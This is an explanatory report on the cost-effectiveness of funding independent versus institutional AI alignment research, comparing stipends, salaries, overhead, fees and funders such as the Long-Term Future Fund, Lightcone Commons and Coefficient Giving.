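# Cost-effectiveness per dollar of independent and institutional alignment research

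## What is being compared, and in whose dollars?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Many alignment researchers work at the companies that build AI. Others work at nonprofits, universities and government institutes, and some work alone on grants. A philanthropic funder can pay for most of these arrangements, and a year's work costs several times more in some than in others.

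A funder with $300,000 could support roughly four or five people for a year at the rates the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, paid two researchers. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report lists $60,000 to Adam Shimi for a year of independent alignment research. By 2023 the fund was paying Logan Smith, who worked on the inner workings of language models, $40,000 every six months, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues in its payout report for May 2023 to March 2024. The same $300,000 would fall a little short of funding one post for a year at an organisation such as Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a baseline budget for 2026 of $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, or about $317,000 each.

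Both figures are rough. The stipends cover living costs but little else that a researcher needs. The Forethought figure divides the whole budget, including events and programmes, by the number of staff, some of whom do not do research. Still, the gap is about four to one, so the two would be equally cost-effective only if the institutional post were much more productive or the independent researchers cost much more than their stipends suggest.

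### The two options and the forms between them

An independent researcher is someone who does research on a grant, without an employer directing the work. The stipend is the part of the grant that pays for the researcher's living costs and time. The researcher chooses the question, arranges any computing and advice, and applies for more funding when the money runs out.

An institutional role is a salaried research post at a nonprofit, university, government institute or AI company. Donations provide most of the funding for nonprofits such as Forethought and the technical safety laboratory Redwood Research, so a donor can pay for nearly a whole post. Universities have other income, and a grant may cover a single part of the research. For example, the *Grants* page of the ARM Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund, lists $200,000 for computing at David Krueger's deep learning and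 alignment group in Cambridge. Taxes fund government institutes, the best known of which is the UK's AI Security Institute. AI companies pay their safety teams from revenue and investors' money.

Many arrangements fall between the two. A fellowship gives people early in their careers a stipend, a mentor and often a desk for a limited time. MATS, the best-known fellowship in alignment, takes cohorts of around 100 scholars and admits 4–7% of applicants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025). A fellow has more direction than an independent researcher and less security than an employee. Graduate study also falls between the two. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund's managers saw the university's social support as an advantage but noted that its mentorship might be less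 relevant to alignment than what a MATS fellow would get.

Fiscal sponsorship causes more confusion. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives a grant on behalf of a person or small group and handles the accounts and legal duties. The charity FAR AI administered a $40,000 grant in this way so that Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid could turn their work on steering language models into academic papers. On paper an organisation received the money, but researchers are still independent if the sponsor only administers the grant and does not direct their work. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform, offers to arrange sponsorship for individuals whose work qualifies as charitable, according to its *Apply for funding* page.

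Some funders let researchers apply separately for resources that an institution would usually provide together. Applicants to the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a programme with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, can ask for grant money, office space and computing power, or only the one they lack. Someone who receives all three has much of what an employer provides, but no manager. When estimating costs, it is better to list what each researcher receives than to debate whether they count as independent or institutional.

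### Who the funders are

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the usual place for individuals to apply for funding. It began in 2017 under the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. When EA Funds, the Centre's grantmaking arm, announced the fund's closure in August 2026, it said the fund had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, or roughly $43,000 a grant. AI was the fund's main subject in later years, though it also paid for work on other long-term risks.

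The managers closed the fund because they wanted to do other things, and because other funders had set up large programmes for the same applicants. The outgoing lead gave a further reason in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*: some of the most exciting grants were also legally complex, such as grants to individuals, and many of these took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre. Researchers' stipends don't account for that time and risk, and therefore understate the price of independent research. The managers kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining money, for existing applicants and the first round of Lightcone Commons, and gave about $0.9 million to a successor.

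That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team. Its founders think the field lacks organisations, but they also accept applications from individuals. Grants usually run from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The whole opening example would therefore be at the top of the fund's range, and one Forethought post for a year would exceed it.

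Lightcone Commons is a platform on which several funders share applications and evaluators. Each evaluator ranks projects by how much the next dollar would achieve, and each funder decides how much to trust each evaluator. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Oliver Habryka's announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), gave an expected size of $15–25 million for the first round, with further rounds every three months. The largest tentative pledge Lightcone Commons listed at the time was $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on condition that others matched it. The platform has since decided its first grants. It accepts both individuals and organisations.

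Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives on a much larger scale, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about ten times what the LTFF gave away in its whole existence. Most of the grants it describes go to organisations, including $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment group under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving also funds individuals for independent study, graduate degrees and career changes, under a separate call for applications. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest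 of rough estimates, lists expected giving for 2026 that totals about $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving, though some rows overlap.

Manifund is at the small end. It gives budgets to regrantors, who know the field, make grants on their own judgement and publish their reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. Many paid for one person to work for a few months or travel to a conference. But although the programme was designed for small grants, the project that received the most in the 2025 cycle was an institution, Forethought. Five regrantors gave it $365,000, enough to pay for a little more than one staff-year.

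### The formula

The comparison rests on one ratio:

value per dollar = (output per research-year × counterfactual share) / full cost

A research-year is one person working full time on research for twelve months. Output is whatever the funder wants from that year, measured in a common unit. Choosing the unit is hard because there is no obvious way to weigh a theoretical argument against a software library or a negative result, but the ratio can be calculated in any unit that applies to both options.

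The counterfactual share is the fraction of the research that would not have happened without the money. While the LTFF was considering an application from a biosecurity researcher, the researcher found outside money for most of the year, and the fund then paid only the missing $17,000. A grant for the full year would have had a low counterfactual share, because most of it would have replaced money the researcher already had. The same problem is harder to see in organisations, where a donor who pays for a post that would have been filled anyway frees the organisation's other money for something else.

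Full cost is everything spent to produce the research-year: pay, taxes and benefits, overhead, supervision and compute. Overhead means offices, operations, administration and management. Compute means paid computing power, including rented chips and access to AI models. Full cost is therefore more than an independent researcher's stipend or an employee's salary.

Setting the two values per dollar equal gives the break-even ratio, the number of times more output the dearer option must yield per year to match the cheaper one:

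break-even ratio = (dearer cost / cheaper cost) × (cheaper option's counterfactual share / dearer option's counterfactual share)

If the counterfactual shares are the same, the second bracket equals one, and a $300,000 post has to produce four times as much in a year as a $75,000 independent researcher to be equally cost-effective. If that researcher also needs $45,000 of compute and supervision, the full cost is $120,000 and the ratio drops to 2.5. An error in the smaller cost changes the ratio a lot, which is a reason to distrust comparisons between a stipend alone and an organisation's whole budget.

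### Marginal and average

New funding pays for the next year of research, and past years may be a poor guide to its value. Under the policy described in *Our grantmaking process*, the ARM Fund's managers consider how an organisation might use additional funding, rather than relying solely on the cost-effectiveness of its existing work.

Marginal and average costs can be close. Forethought also published an expansion budget of $5.1 million for 16.02 staff. The extra $1.0 million would fund 3.09 more staff at about $324,000 each, compared with an average of $317,000. Because the totals are rounded to the nearest $100,000, the true marginal cost could be between about $290,000 and $356,000, so it is unclear whether an added post would cost more or less than the average. A programme that already has its premises, staff and mentors may be able to add a person for much less than its average cost.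 A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* put the cost of one more place in a MATS cohort at $20,000 to $25,000, though that pays for a fellowship place, not a research-year.

The margin probably matters more for output. The LTFF approved 159 of 825 applications in the eleven months to March 2024, about 19%. With slightly more money it would have funded the best of those it turned down, which it judged weaker than its average grantee. Similarly, a donor may admire Forethought's published work on AI-enabled coups, but a new donation pays for the next candidate on the hiring list, who did not write it. Averages also describe a typical grant in this field poorly. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing and a few to make up for the rest, so an average drawn from a fund's history may depend on a handful of successes.

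### Whose dollars

Full cost also depends on whose spending is counted. Philanthropic cost is what donors pay, while total cost is what everyone pays, including companies, taxpayers and the researchers themselves.

Philanthropic cost and total cost differ most for a safety researcher at an AI company. The philanthropic cost is zero, but the total cost is high because the company provides computing and a salary that nonprofits struggle to match. (Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to budget for higher pay so that they can compete.) Since donors pay nothing for this research, its value per philanthropic dollar is undefined, not infinite. The position still uses money and a scarce researcher who could have worked elsewhere, so any estimate of what alignment research costs society should include it.

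Some independent researchers also bear part of the cost of their work by accepting less than they could earn elsewhere. The LTFF gave Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, a stipend of $71,000, which Zhang and colleagues described as substantially below what he could have earned otherwise. Someone who could earn $200,000 and accepts $80,000 is in effect donating $120,000 a year. A $300,000 post costs 3.75 times as much as this person in philanthropic dollars, but 1.5 times as much if forgone pay counts as a cost. Counting the pay that nonprofit employees forgo when they turn down company salaries would widen the gap again.

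Companies also subsidise outside research. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, its model-training service, for safety research on models with downloadable weights (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The credits make a researcher cheaper for a donor to fund, but someone still has to pay for the chips.

Pooled programmes make double counting easy. The Alignment Project, a grant programme of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), combines government, company and philanthropic money. AISI puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If OpenAI credited all the resulting research to its own contribution, the research would appear to cost about a fifth of what it did, and every other partner could claim the same papers. Each partner should count only the research that its own money added.

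Philanthropic cost is the natural measure for a donor deciding on the next grant, because the donor's budget is the limit. Total cost is the better check on whether an option is efficient or has only shifted costs to someone else. The distinction may matter more as AI companies' wealth flows into philanthropy. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, in addition to the obvious exposure of company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Donations and company research budgets could then shrink together, and a funder that had counted on companies to cover part of the cost would have to make up the difference from a smaller budget.

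## What does a year of independent research cost?

The stipend is the largest part of what an independent researcher costs, and most of the public evidence on stipends comes from the Long-Term Future Fund. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants worth $12.16 million that the fund paid between January 2022 and April 2023, and explains how the fund decided what to pay people. The figures are dated, since they describe the job market of 2022 and early 2023 and the fund has closed. But they show how a stipend compares with a salary, and a few newer grants give some idea of how rates have changed.

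### The 70% rule

The fund usually started from 70% of what the applicant could earn in industry. Caleb Parikh, then director of EA Funds, described the procedure in an appendix to the 2023 report. A fund manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the place where they planned to do the research, then compared 70% of that salary with the stipend requested. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount based on the applicant's track record and other factors. The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the size of the grant.

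Managers were more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. Of two applicants who could each earn $200,000, one who asked for the full amount might get $140,000, while one who asked for $80,000 might well get $80,000. In practice the rule worked like a soft ceiling, and managers used it especially for new, unproven applicants.

Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, used the same anchor and saw it as a compromise. He thought stipends that were too low would lose many of the best people to industry, while stipends that were too high would attract people who wanted an income with little supervision and could get away with showing little progress. Parikh added that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. The rule would give them $280,000, more than the fund paid any alignment researcher in that period.

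A stipend is also worth less than a salary of the same size. Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes, administration and other things that an employer often takes care of. The conversion is:

equivalent employee pay = stipend / (1 + self-employment costs as a share of pay)

For someone who could earn $200,000 in industry, the 70% rule gives a stipend of $140,000. Dividing by 1.2 to 1.4 converts that to an employee salary of about $117,000 to $100,000, which is 58 to 50% of the industry salary. To give the researcher the equivalent of a 70% salary, the fund would have to pay $168,000 to $196,000.

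It is unclear how often managers added this extra amount. Habryka gave both principles as reasons for the $220,000 stipend he recommended for Alexander Turner, who studies how AI systems form goals. If he took 70% of what Turner could earn in industry and then increased that amount by 20 to 40%, he was assuming industry pay of about $224,000 to $262,000. If he didn't add the increase, he was assuming about $314,000.

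Some readers of the 2023 report disputed the choice of industry pay as the benchmark. One asked why the fund didn't match academic pay, since many grantees were doing academic work. Another replied that professors also get prestige and tenure, while a fund can only offer money. A third pointed to a computer science professor at Berkeley who earned over $300,000 before consulting, but that is not a very useful comparison because most grantees were closer in seniority to graduate students, postdocs and new professors. The objection seems right for a person whose alternative is a postdoc, but not for one with an offer from an AI company. A funder who pays everyone by the industry benchmark will pay some people more than they would have accepted.

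Habryka had his own doubts after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field. Many good projects could no longer pay their previous stipends. He thought it plausible that the fund should cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talented people in order to cope better with the next shock, but he hadn't made up his mind.

### What the fund paid

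Annual rates varied greatly. The table shows the rates for selected alignment grants from the 2023 report, calculated as each grant's amount divided by its length in years.

| Researcher | Grant | Length | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iván Godoy | $6,000 | 6 months | $12,000 |
| Zhengbo Xiang | $30,000 | 18 months | $20,000 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | $20,000 | 6 months | $40,000 |
| Tamsin Leake | $30,000 | 6 months | $60,000 |
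| Jeremy Gillen | $40,000 | 6 months | $80,000 |
| Joseph Bloom | $50,000 | 6 months | $100,000 |
| Nicholas Kees Dupuis | $120,000 | 12 months | $120,000 |
| Gergely Szucs | $70,000 | 6 months | $140,000 |
| John Wentworth | $180,000 | 12 months | $180,000 |
| Alexander Turner | $220,000 | 12 months | $220,000 |

Location and seniority explain some of the spread. Godoy planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires, and the fund's procedure took local industry pay into account. Turner had received several earlier grants from the fund, and Habryka rated them among its best of recent years, although he doubted the research directions Turner chose. Bargaining probably explains the rest. Because the fund usually paid modest requests in full, two people with similar skills in the same city could be paid very different rates. The grant list doesn't include the amounts people asked for, so there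 is no way to tell how much each factor mattered.

A funder can't count on hiring only in cheap places. Habryka, who now runs Lightcone Commons, has found it nearly impossible to send grants to India or Russia. After an applicant in India suggested a contract for research services instead of a grant, Habryka said he would look into it.

Some of the low rates also understate the cost of a year of research. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning and alignment, received $100,000 for two years, but the grant covered only half of Kosoy's stipend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, paid the other half, so the full rate was about $100,000 a year. Other grants paid for study as well as research, so a year of funding bought less than a year of research. Simon Möller's $65,000 for six months, for instance, covered a course of study and a project.

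Rates didn't clearly rise over the next year. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists $82,298 for twelve months of alignment research by Samuel Brown. His 2022 grant was $47,074 for six months, or about $94,000 a year, so the later rate was 13% lower. Logan Smith's rate was $80,000 a year in both reports. Rates may have stayed down because the fund was short of money for much of 2023.

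### Ten years of work for $1 million

Linchuan Zhang, another of the fund's managers, estimated in late 2024 that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work at a typical stipend of about $100,000 a year.

The price looks slightly lower in the 2023 grants. Leaving out degree funding, part-time grants and Kosoy's half-stipend, that list has 37 grants to single, named people for alignment research or study with a stated length of at least six months. Together they come to about $2.14 million for 27.4 years, or $78,000 a year. At that price, $1 million would have bought nearly 13 years. The median rate was lower, at $60,000, because a few expensive researchers pull the average up. Some of the cheapest grants may have gone to people with other income, in which case the true cost of their time was higher.

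Grants that the fund nearly rejected are a better guide to what more money would have bought. A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund describes several of these in disguised form. One is $60,000 for six months of independent work on detecting deception in language models, which is $120,000 a year. Another is $65,000 for three people to spend three months building a test of whether language models pursue goals. That is nine months of work, or about $87,000 a year per person. At these rates, $1 million buys between eight and twelve years of one person's work, so Zhang's figure looks about right.

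This average covers very different people. Zhang also considered splitting the $1 million roughly in half between people in training and established researchers. He expected this to support five to ten people in training and two to five full-time independent researchers. The established researchers would then get $100,000 to $250,000 each, a range that includes both Wentworth and Turner. At those rates, $1 million would fund about four to ten years of work by established researchers.

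At $100,000 a year, the $300,000 in the opening example pays for three independent researchers instead of four or five.

### Grants since 2025

Few recent grants have both a stated amount and a stated length, but Manifund lists two in its 2025 cycle. One regrantor gave $32,000 towards a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering, a rate of $128,000 a year. Another regrantor gave two payments of $10,000 towards three months of full-time work on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, a rate of $80,000 a year. Either recipient may have had other funding. The two rates average $104,000, close to Zhang's figure, but two grants are too few to show whether stipends have kept up with pay at AI companies.

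Most of the other grants were too small to pay for much research time. The 2025 cycle had 146 grants worth about $2.0 million, an average of less than $14,000. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a 2026 round that offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, open to individuals with no legal entity. At $100,000 a year, $5,000 pays for less than three weeks and $50,000 pays for six months.

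The Transformative AI Fund can pay for a whole year. Its usual limit of about $150,000 would cover the $140,000 stipend in the example above but not Turner's. EA Funds promised the new fund's first quarterly report by the end of 2026, with a breakdown by grant size that should give a better idea of current costs.

### Costs outside the stipend

Someone has to find the researcher, judge the application, check that the grant is legal and send the money. *Lightcone Commons* lists fees for much of this work. On top of each grant, funders pay a 3% platform fee and another 2% to the evaluator who recommended it. The platform fee covers payments, final checks and contracts with recipients that aren't registered charities. With both fees, a $140,000 stipend costs a funder $147,000. Funders who give large amounts pay less, and the platform waived both fees on the money it received from the Long-Term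 Future Fund.

The same percentage fee applies to organisations' grants, so it doesn't make independent research more expensive by comparison. Fixed costs do make it more expensive, because a small grant can take nearly as much work as a large one.

Data on EA Funds give a rough estimate of these fixed costs. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave EA Funds $602,000 for its operating expenses in 2025. EA Funds' *Grants Database* counts 1,591 grants across all its funds between 2017 and 2025, or about 177 a year, which works out to $3,400 a grant. The true number could easily be half or double that, since EA Funds may have had other income for its operations and the number of grants changes from year to year. A fixed cost of $3,400 is about 8% of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of $43,000, 23% of a $15,000 grant (about the average at Manifund), and only 1% of a $300,000 grant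 to an organisation. Funders who make very small grants therefore have to spend much less time on each one, for example by giving regrantors their own budgets.

Rejected applications add to the cost of the ones that succeed. Bergal and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 37.4%, so the fund received 2.7 applications for every grant it made. In the eleven months to March 2024, the rate fell to 19%, or 5.2 applications per grant. If the managers spent the same time on each application, evaluation time per funded researcher almost doubled.

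Donors who choose grants themselves also spend their own time. Habryka recommends about 50 hours for a funder picking projects directly in a Lightcone Commons round, and about 10 for one mainly deciding which evaluators to trust. If the funder's time is worth $100 an hour, 50 hours cost $5,000, which is 10% of a $50,000 budget and 0.5% of a $1 million budget. EA Funds similarly argues for giving through a fund because its staff can add one more grant with little extra overhead, while a donor working alone takes on nearly the full overhead each time.

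Legal work is harder to price. Grants to individuals took the Long-Term Future Fund extra time, and Parikh had begun to limit which grants he would consider because of the Centre for Effective Altruism's constraints, so the fund never made some grants. EA Funds and the Centre are working on processes that should reduce the problem for the new fund.

A fiscal sponsor takes over some of the legal work, usually for a percentage of the grant. Ashgro, for example, administered the grant to Robert Miles that included his $71,000 stipend. A fee of 5 to 10% would add $5,000 to $10,000 to a $100,000 stipend. Funders on Lightcone Commons may not need to pay for a separate sponsor, because the platform can arrange its own.

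Independent researchers also need somewhere to work, and they have to apply for the next grant while doing the research that the current one pays for. Someone who spends two weeks of every six-month grant on applications loses about 8% of their research time. Funding delays can also leave gaps between grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days in the period to April 2023. Later that year, the fund put roughly the weakest 40% of the grants above its bar on hold because it was unsure of its income. One applicant had emailed twice in four months without a reply, and the fund apologised for the delay. Administrative changes also stopped EA Funds from processing new grant recommendations throughout June and July 2025, according to EA Funds' *April to June 2025* (2025).

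Lightcone Commons closed applications for its first round on August 23, 2026, with recommendations due about two months later and payment within another month. Habryka expects the average wait to fall to about two months, and hopes to cut it to two or three weeks by holding monthly rounds in 2027. Some funders also give individual grantors a budget to pay promising applicants immediately.

A researcher who has a two-month gap after every six-month grant is paid for only nine months of each year. At an annual rate of $140,000, that is $105,000, equivalent to an employee's salary of about $75,000 to $87,500. If the researcher keeps working through the gaps, the funder gets two free months of research for every six it pays for. If the researcher stops, the funder may lose them altogether. EA Funds expects some applicants who can't get money in time to choose a PhD or a secure job instead.

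These costs add noticeably to what a funder pays for a year of independent research, but the total is still well below Forethought's budget of $317,000 per staff member. A $100,000 stipend plus 5% in fees comes to $105,000. A separate fiscal sponsor at 10% brings it to $115,000, and if the researcher also loses 8% of the year to applications, a full research-year costs about $125,000. None of these figures includes compute or supervision. Forethought's budget is 2.5 to 3 times these totals, compared with four to five times a stipend of $60,000 to $80,000 alone.

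## What does a year of salaried research cost, and what does the overhead buy?

Most US nonprofits must publish a yearly tax return, Form 990, that lists their spending, their senior staff's pay and the number of people they employed. Dividing spending by staff gives a quick estimate of what a year of salaried research costs. But few alignment organisations only do research, so the estimate needs correcting for their other work.

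### Spending per head

FAR AI does technical safety research, and its figures come from its 2024 tax return on Siviq, a database of nonprofit filings. METR tests what the most advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Its 2024 figures come from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* gives Redwood Research's 2022 spending, and Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc* gives its number of staff. Apart Research runs weekend hackathons and a fellowship, mostly online. Its figures are the least reliable because they come from Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Annual Budget*, which software compiled from a fundraising target.

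| Organisation | Spending | Staff | Spending per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 | $8.23 million | about 20 (estimate) | about $400,000 |
| FAR AI, 2024 | $8.60 million | 22 | $391,000 |
| Redwood Research, 2022 | $12.76 million | 38 | $336,000 |
| Forethought, 2026 budget | $4.1 million | 12.93 | $317,000 |
| Apart Research, 2025 budget | $0.95 million | 8 | $119,000 |

The METR headcount is an estimate because ProPublica's summary doesn't include one. Salaries and wages came to $4.08 million, or 49.6% of spending. If the average employee earned $200,000, which is roughly in line with the technical staff whose pay METR had to disclose, the cost of a staff-year was:

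average pay / share of spending that goes on pay = $200,000 / 0.496 = about $400,000

This is the cost per employee, including those who don't do research. METR now lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy staff. If the ratio of technical to operations staff was similar in 2024, METR spent over $500,000 per technical employee.

The headcounts also measure different things. Forethought and Apart count full-time equivalents, while Form 990 headcounts include everyone who worked for an organisation during the year, even for a month. FAR AI's wages average $91,000 per person on that count, but it paid a research scientist $136,000 and a research engineer $135,000. Many of the 22 people counted probably worked for only part of the year, so the table understates the cost of a full year of work.

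FAR AI spent only about a third of its money on its own research. That research cost $2.96 million directly, or $3.38 million with a proportional share of management costs. FAR AI also spent $1.96 million on events, $1.46 million on grants to others, $1.14 million on a research hub in Berkeley and $1.09 million on management.

The tax return doesn't give the number of researchers, but we can roughly estimate it from IT spending. FAR AI spent $1.93 million on IT, nearly as much as the $2.26 million it spent on all pay and benefits. Laptops and office software for such a small staff would cost far less, so most of this was probably compute. If nearly all of it went to research, about $1.0 million was left for the researchers and their other expenses. That would pay for about seven people at $144,000 each, the research scientist's total pay and benefits. On that estimate, a research-year cost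 about $480,000 with compute and $210,000 without it. Contractors could change both figures, since Form 990 doesn't count them as employees.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* gives a later count of 15 researchers and a plan to grow to more than 30. Dividing the 2024 research cost, including compute, by 15 would give $226,000 per researcher, but the team was probably smaller in 2024.

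Redwood's figure also covers more than research. It ran Constellation, a large shared office in Berkeley for several safety organisations, and held bootcamps for junior researchers. Several of its technical staff left during 2023, and total spending fell from $12.6 million that year to $2.9 million in 2024. Nearly all of the 2024 wages went to three people, one of whom left in July. Dividing spending by their time gives more than $1.1 million per staff-year, which is implausibly high for a researcher. About $2.2 million of the spending was not wages, and may have included payments to contractors who also did research.

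Operations are a larger part of the budget at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It spent $6.51 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. MIRI (2025) gives a median projection of about $8 million for 2026, with $2.3 million for research, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.6 million for operations. MIRI has mostly stopped doing technical alignment research, and most of the research money now pays for work on how governments could halt the race to superintelligence. Still, the budget shows how to include operations in the cost of research. Dividing operations between research and outreach in proportion to their size gives:

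full cost of research = $2.3 million × (1 + 2.6 / 5.5) = $3.4 million

Research staff account for $2.1 million of this, so each dollar spent on them comes with 61 cents of other spending. A researcher who receives $200,000 in pay and benefits therefore costs MIRI about $323,000 in total, close to Forethought's average.

Research costs are harder to estimate for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It was part of a fiscal sponsor until January 2026, when it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It is also setting up a team to sell safety products, starting with a tool for monitoring AI agents. Companies don't file Form 990, and even a published spending total would now combine research with product development.

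Apart's average of $119,000 is slightly below the $125,000 estimated earlier for an independent researcher with a fiscal sponsor. Its staff cost $86,400 each and work remotely. Employing people through an organisation evidently doesn't have to be expensive, and Bay Area salaries and compute probably explain much of the cost elsewhere. But Apart's staff spend much of their time running programmes for other people, so $119,000 doesn't buy a full year of research.

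### What employers pay now

METR (2026) advertises base pay of $285,548 to $503,116 for its technical staff and will consider paying exceptional researchers much more. An older, undated advert from METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. The bottom of the range has risen 81% and the top 38%, though the two adverts may not describe quite the same job.

These salaries also give some idea of pay at AI companies, because METR's *Careers* page describes them as competitive with the top AI labs. Total pay at those companies can be much higher, since they also give employees shares, which a nonprofit can't.

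Other nonprofits have paid less. FAR AI paid its research scientist $136,000 in 2024, less than half the bottom of METR's current range. Redwood paid Ryan Greenblatt, then its chief scientist, $315,000 that year. He now works at METR.

Salaries have risen, so the 2024 averages are out of date. In 2024, METR spent roughly $200,000 per employee on things other than wages. If that hasn't changed, a new researcher at METR costs about $490,000 to $700,000 a year. The true cost is higher because AI companies give METR free use of their models.

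That is four to almost six times the cost of a $125,000 independent researcher, but someone who could get a job at METR would probably ask for a larger stipend. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's 70% rule, a person who could earn $285,548 would get about $200,000. With the same allowances for fees, a fiscal sponsor and time lost to applications, a year of their research would cost $250,000, and the METR post would cost about twice as much. Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from comparing junior independent researchers with well-paid employees.

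### University overhead

Universities usually charge overhead, which covers expenses like buildings, libraries and administration, as a percentage of a grant's other costs. In the United States, each university negotiates this indirect-cost rate with the federal government. The rate applies to most direct costs, such as researchers' pay, but usually not to expensive equipment or student tuition. At leading research universities it is often between 50 and 70%.

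Suppose a professor wants to hire a postdoc for a year. Pay and benefits cost $117,000, travel and cloud computing cost $13,000, and a server costs $20,000. The direct costs are $150,000, and the rate applies to everything except the server:

- at a rate of 60%: $150,000 + 0.60 × $130,000 = $228,000
- at a rate of 15%: $150,000 + 0.15 × $130,000 = $169,500
- at a rate of 10%: $150,000 + 0.10 × $130,000 = $163,000

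A 60% rate doesn't mean that 60% of the grant goes on overhead. In this example overhead is $78,000 out of $228,000, or 34%.

Many private foundations pay only 10 or 15% for overhead. A foundation paying 10% would save $65,000 on the postdoc compared with one paying 60%, but the total cost would stay the same because the university would still have to heat the building and run the payroll.

In February 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, announced that it would pay no more than 15% for overhead, noting that universities already accept low rates from foundations. Universities replied that they can do so only because federal grants help pay for the buildings, and that foundations let them charge some items directly that federal rules treat as overhead. Universities and state governments sued, and federal courts blocked the cap. The dispute matters to donors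 in alignment research even though the agency isn't a major funder of the field. If federal agencies paid less overhead, universities would have less money to subsidise private grants and might start refusing those that pay 10%.

MIRI's overhead rate is 47% and FAR AI's is 14%, calculated in roughly the same way. Part of the difference is bookkeeping, since FAR AI counts nearly all its rent as programme spending. Moving that rent into overhead would raise its rate to 23%. Funders should check what a low rate includes before treating it as a sign of efficiency.

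### Fellowships

A fellowship place costs much less than a salaried post. One more place at MATS costs an estimated $20,000 to $25,000, for a main programme of about three months. At that rate, a year of one person's time would cost $80,000 to $100,000, about the same as an independent researcher's stipend.

That is only the marginal cost to MATS. Many mentors also have jobs elsewhere, and their employers pay for some of their time. Most fellows are new to the field and spend part of the programme learning, so a year of fellowship places probably produces less research than a year of work by an experienced researcher. The Anthropic Fellows Program costs donors nothing because Anthropic pays for it.

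Hiring employees also costs Apart Research more than supporting participants. It says that donations of $1,000 to $12,500 would let it support more people and hold more hackathons, while it would need $80,000 to $100,000 to make key hires.

### What the overhead buys

Some of an institution's overhead pays for things that independent researchers have to buy themselves. Other things they usually can't buy at all.

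| What an employer provides | What it costs | What an independent researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Desk and colleagues | $23,000 to $29,000 per member at FAR AI's hub | Work at home, rent a desk or join a hub |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 13% of wages at FAR AI | Pay them out of the stipend |
| Legal work, accounting and insurance | $184,000 a year at FAR AI | Use a fiscal sponsor or hire an accountant |
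| Hiring | Staff time and paid work trials at METR | Rely on the funder's review |
| Pay between projects | MIRI aims for two years of reserves | Live on savings |

Dividing the $1.14 million that FAR AI spent on its hub by its 40 to 50 members gives about $25,000 per desk. That includes weekly seminars and a programme for new organisations, so an ordinary desk would cost less. But it is a reasonable price for a place among other safety researchers, which is part of what an institution offers. Adding it to the earlier $125,000 brings an independent research-year to about $150,000, excluding compute and supervision. Forethought's average is 2.1 times that.

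Benefits can be worth a lot more than FAR AI's 13%. METR matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, which is worth almost $23,000 a year at the bottom of its pay range. It also provides health insurance, 21 weeks of parental leave, equipment, coaching for managers, and lunch and dinner. An independent researcher has to replace the insurance and equipment but can do without the meals. Parental leave is harder to replace, because few people can save five months' income from a stipend.

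Overhead also buys legal help with immigration. METR can usually sponsor a US work visa for technical staff, and as a nonprofit it can avoid the annual visa lottery. A grant alone doesn't give a foreign researcher the right to work in Berkeley, so their practical options may be a job at an institution or independent work in another country, where living costs could well be lower.

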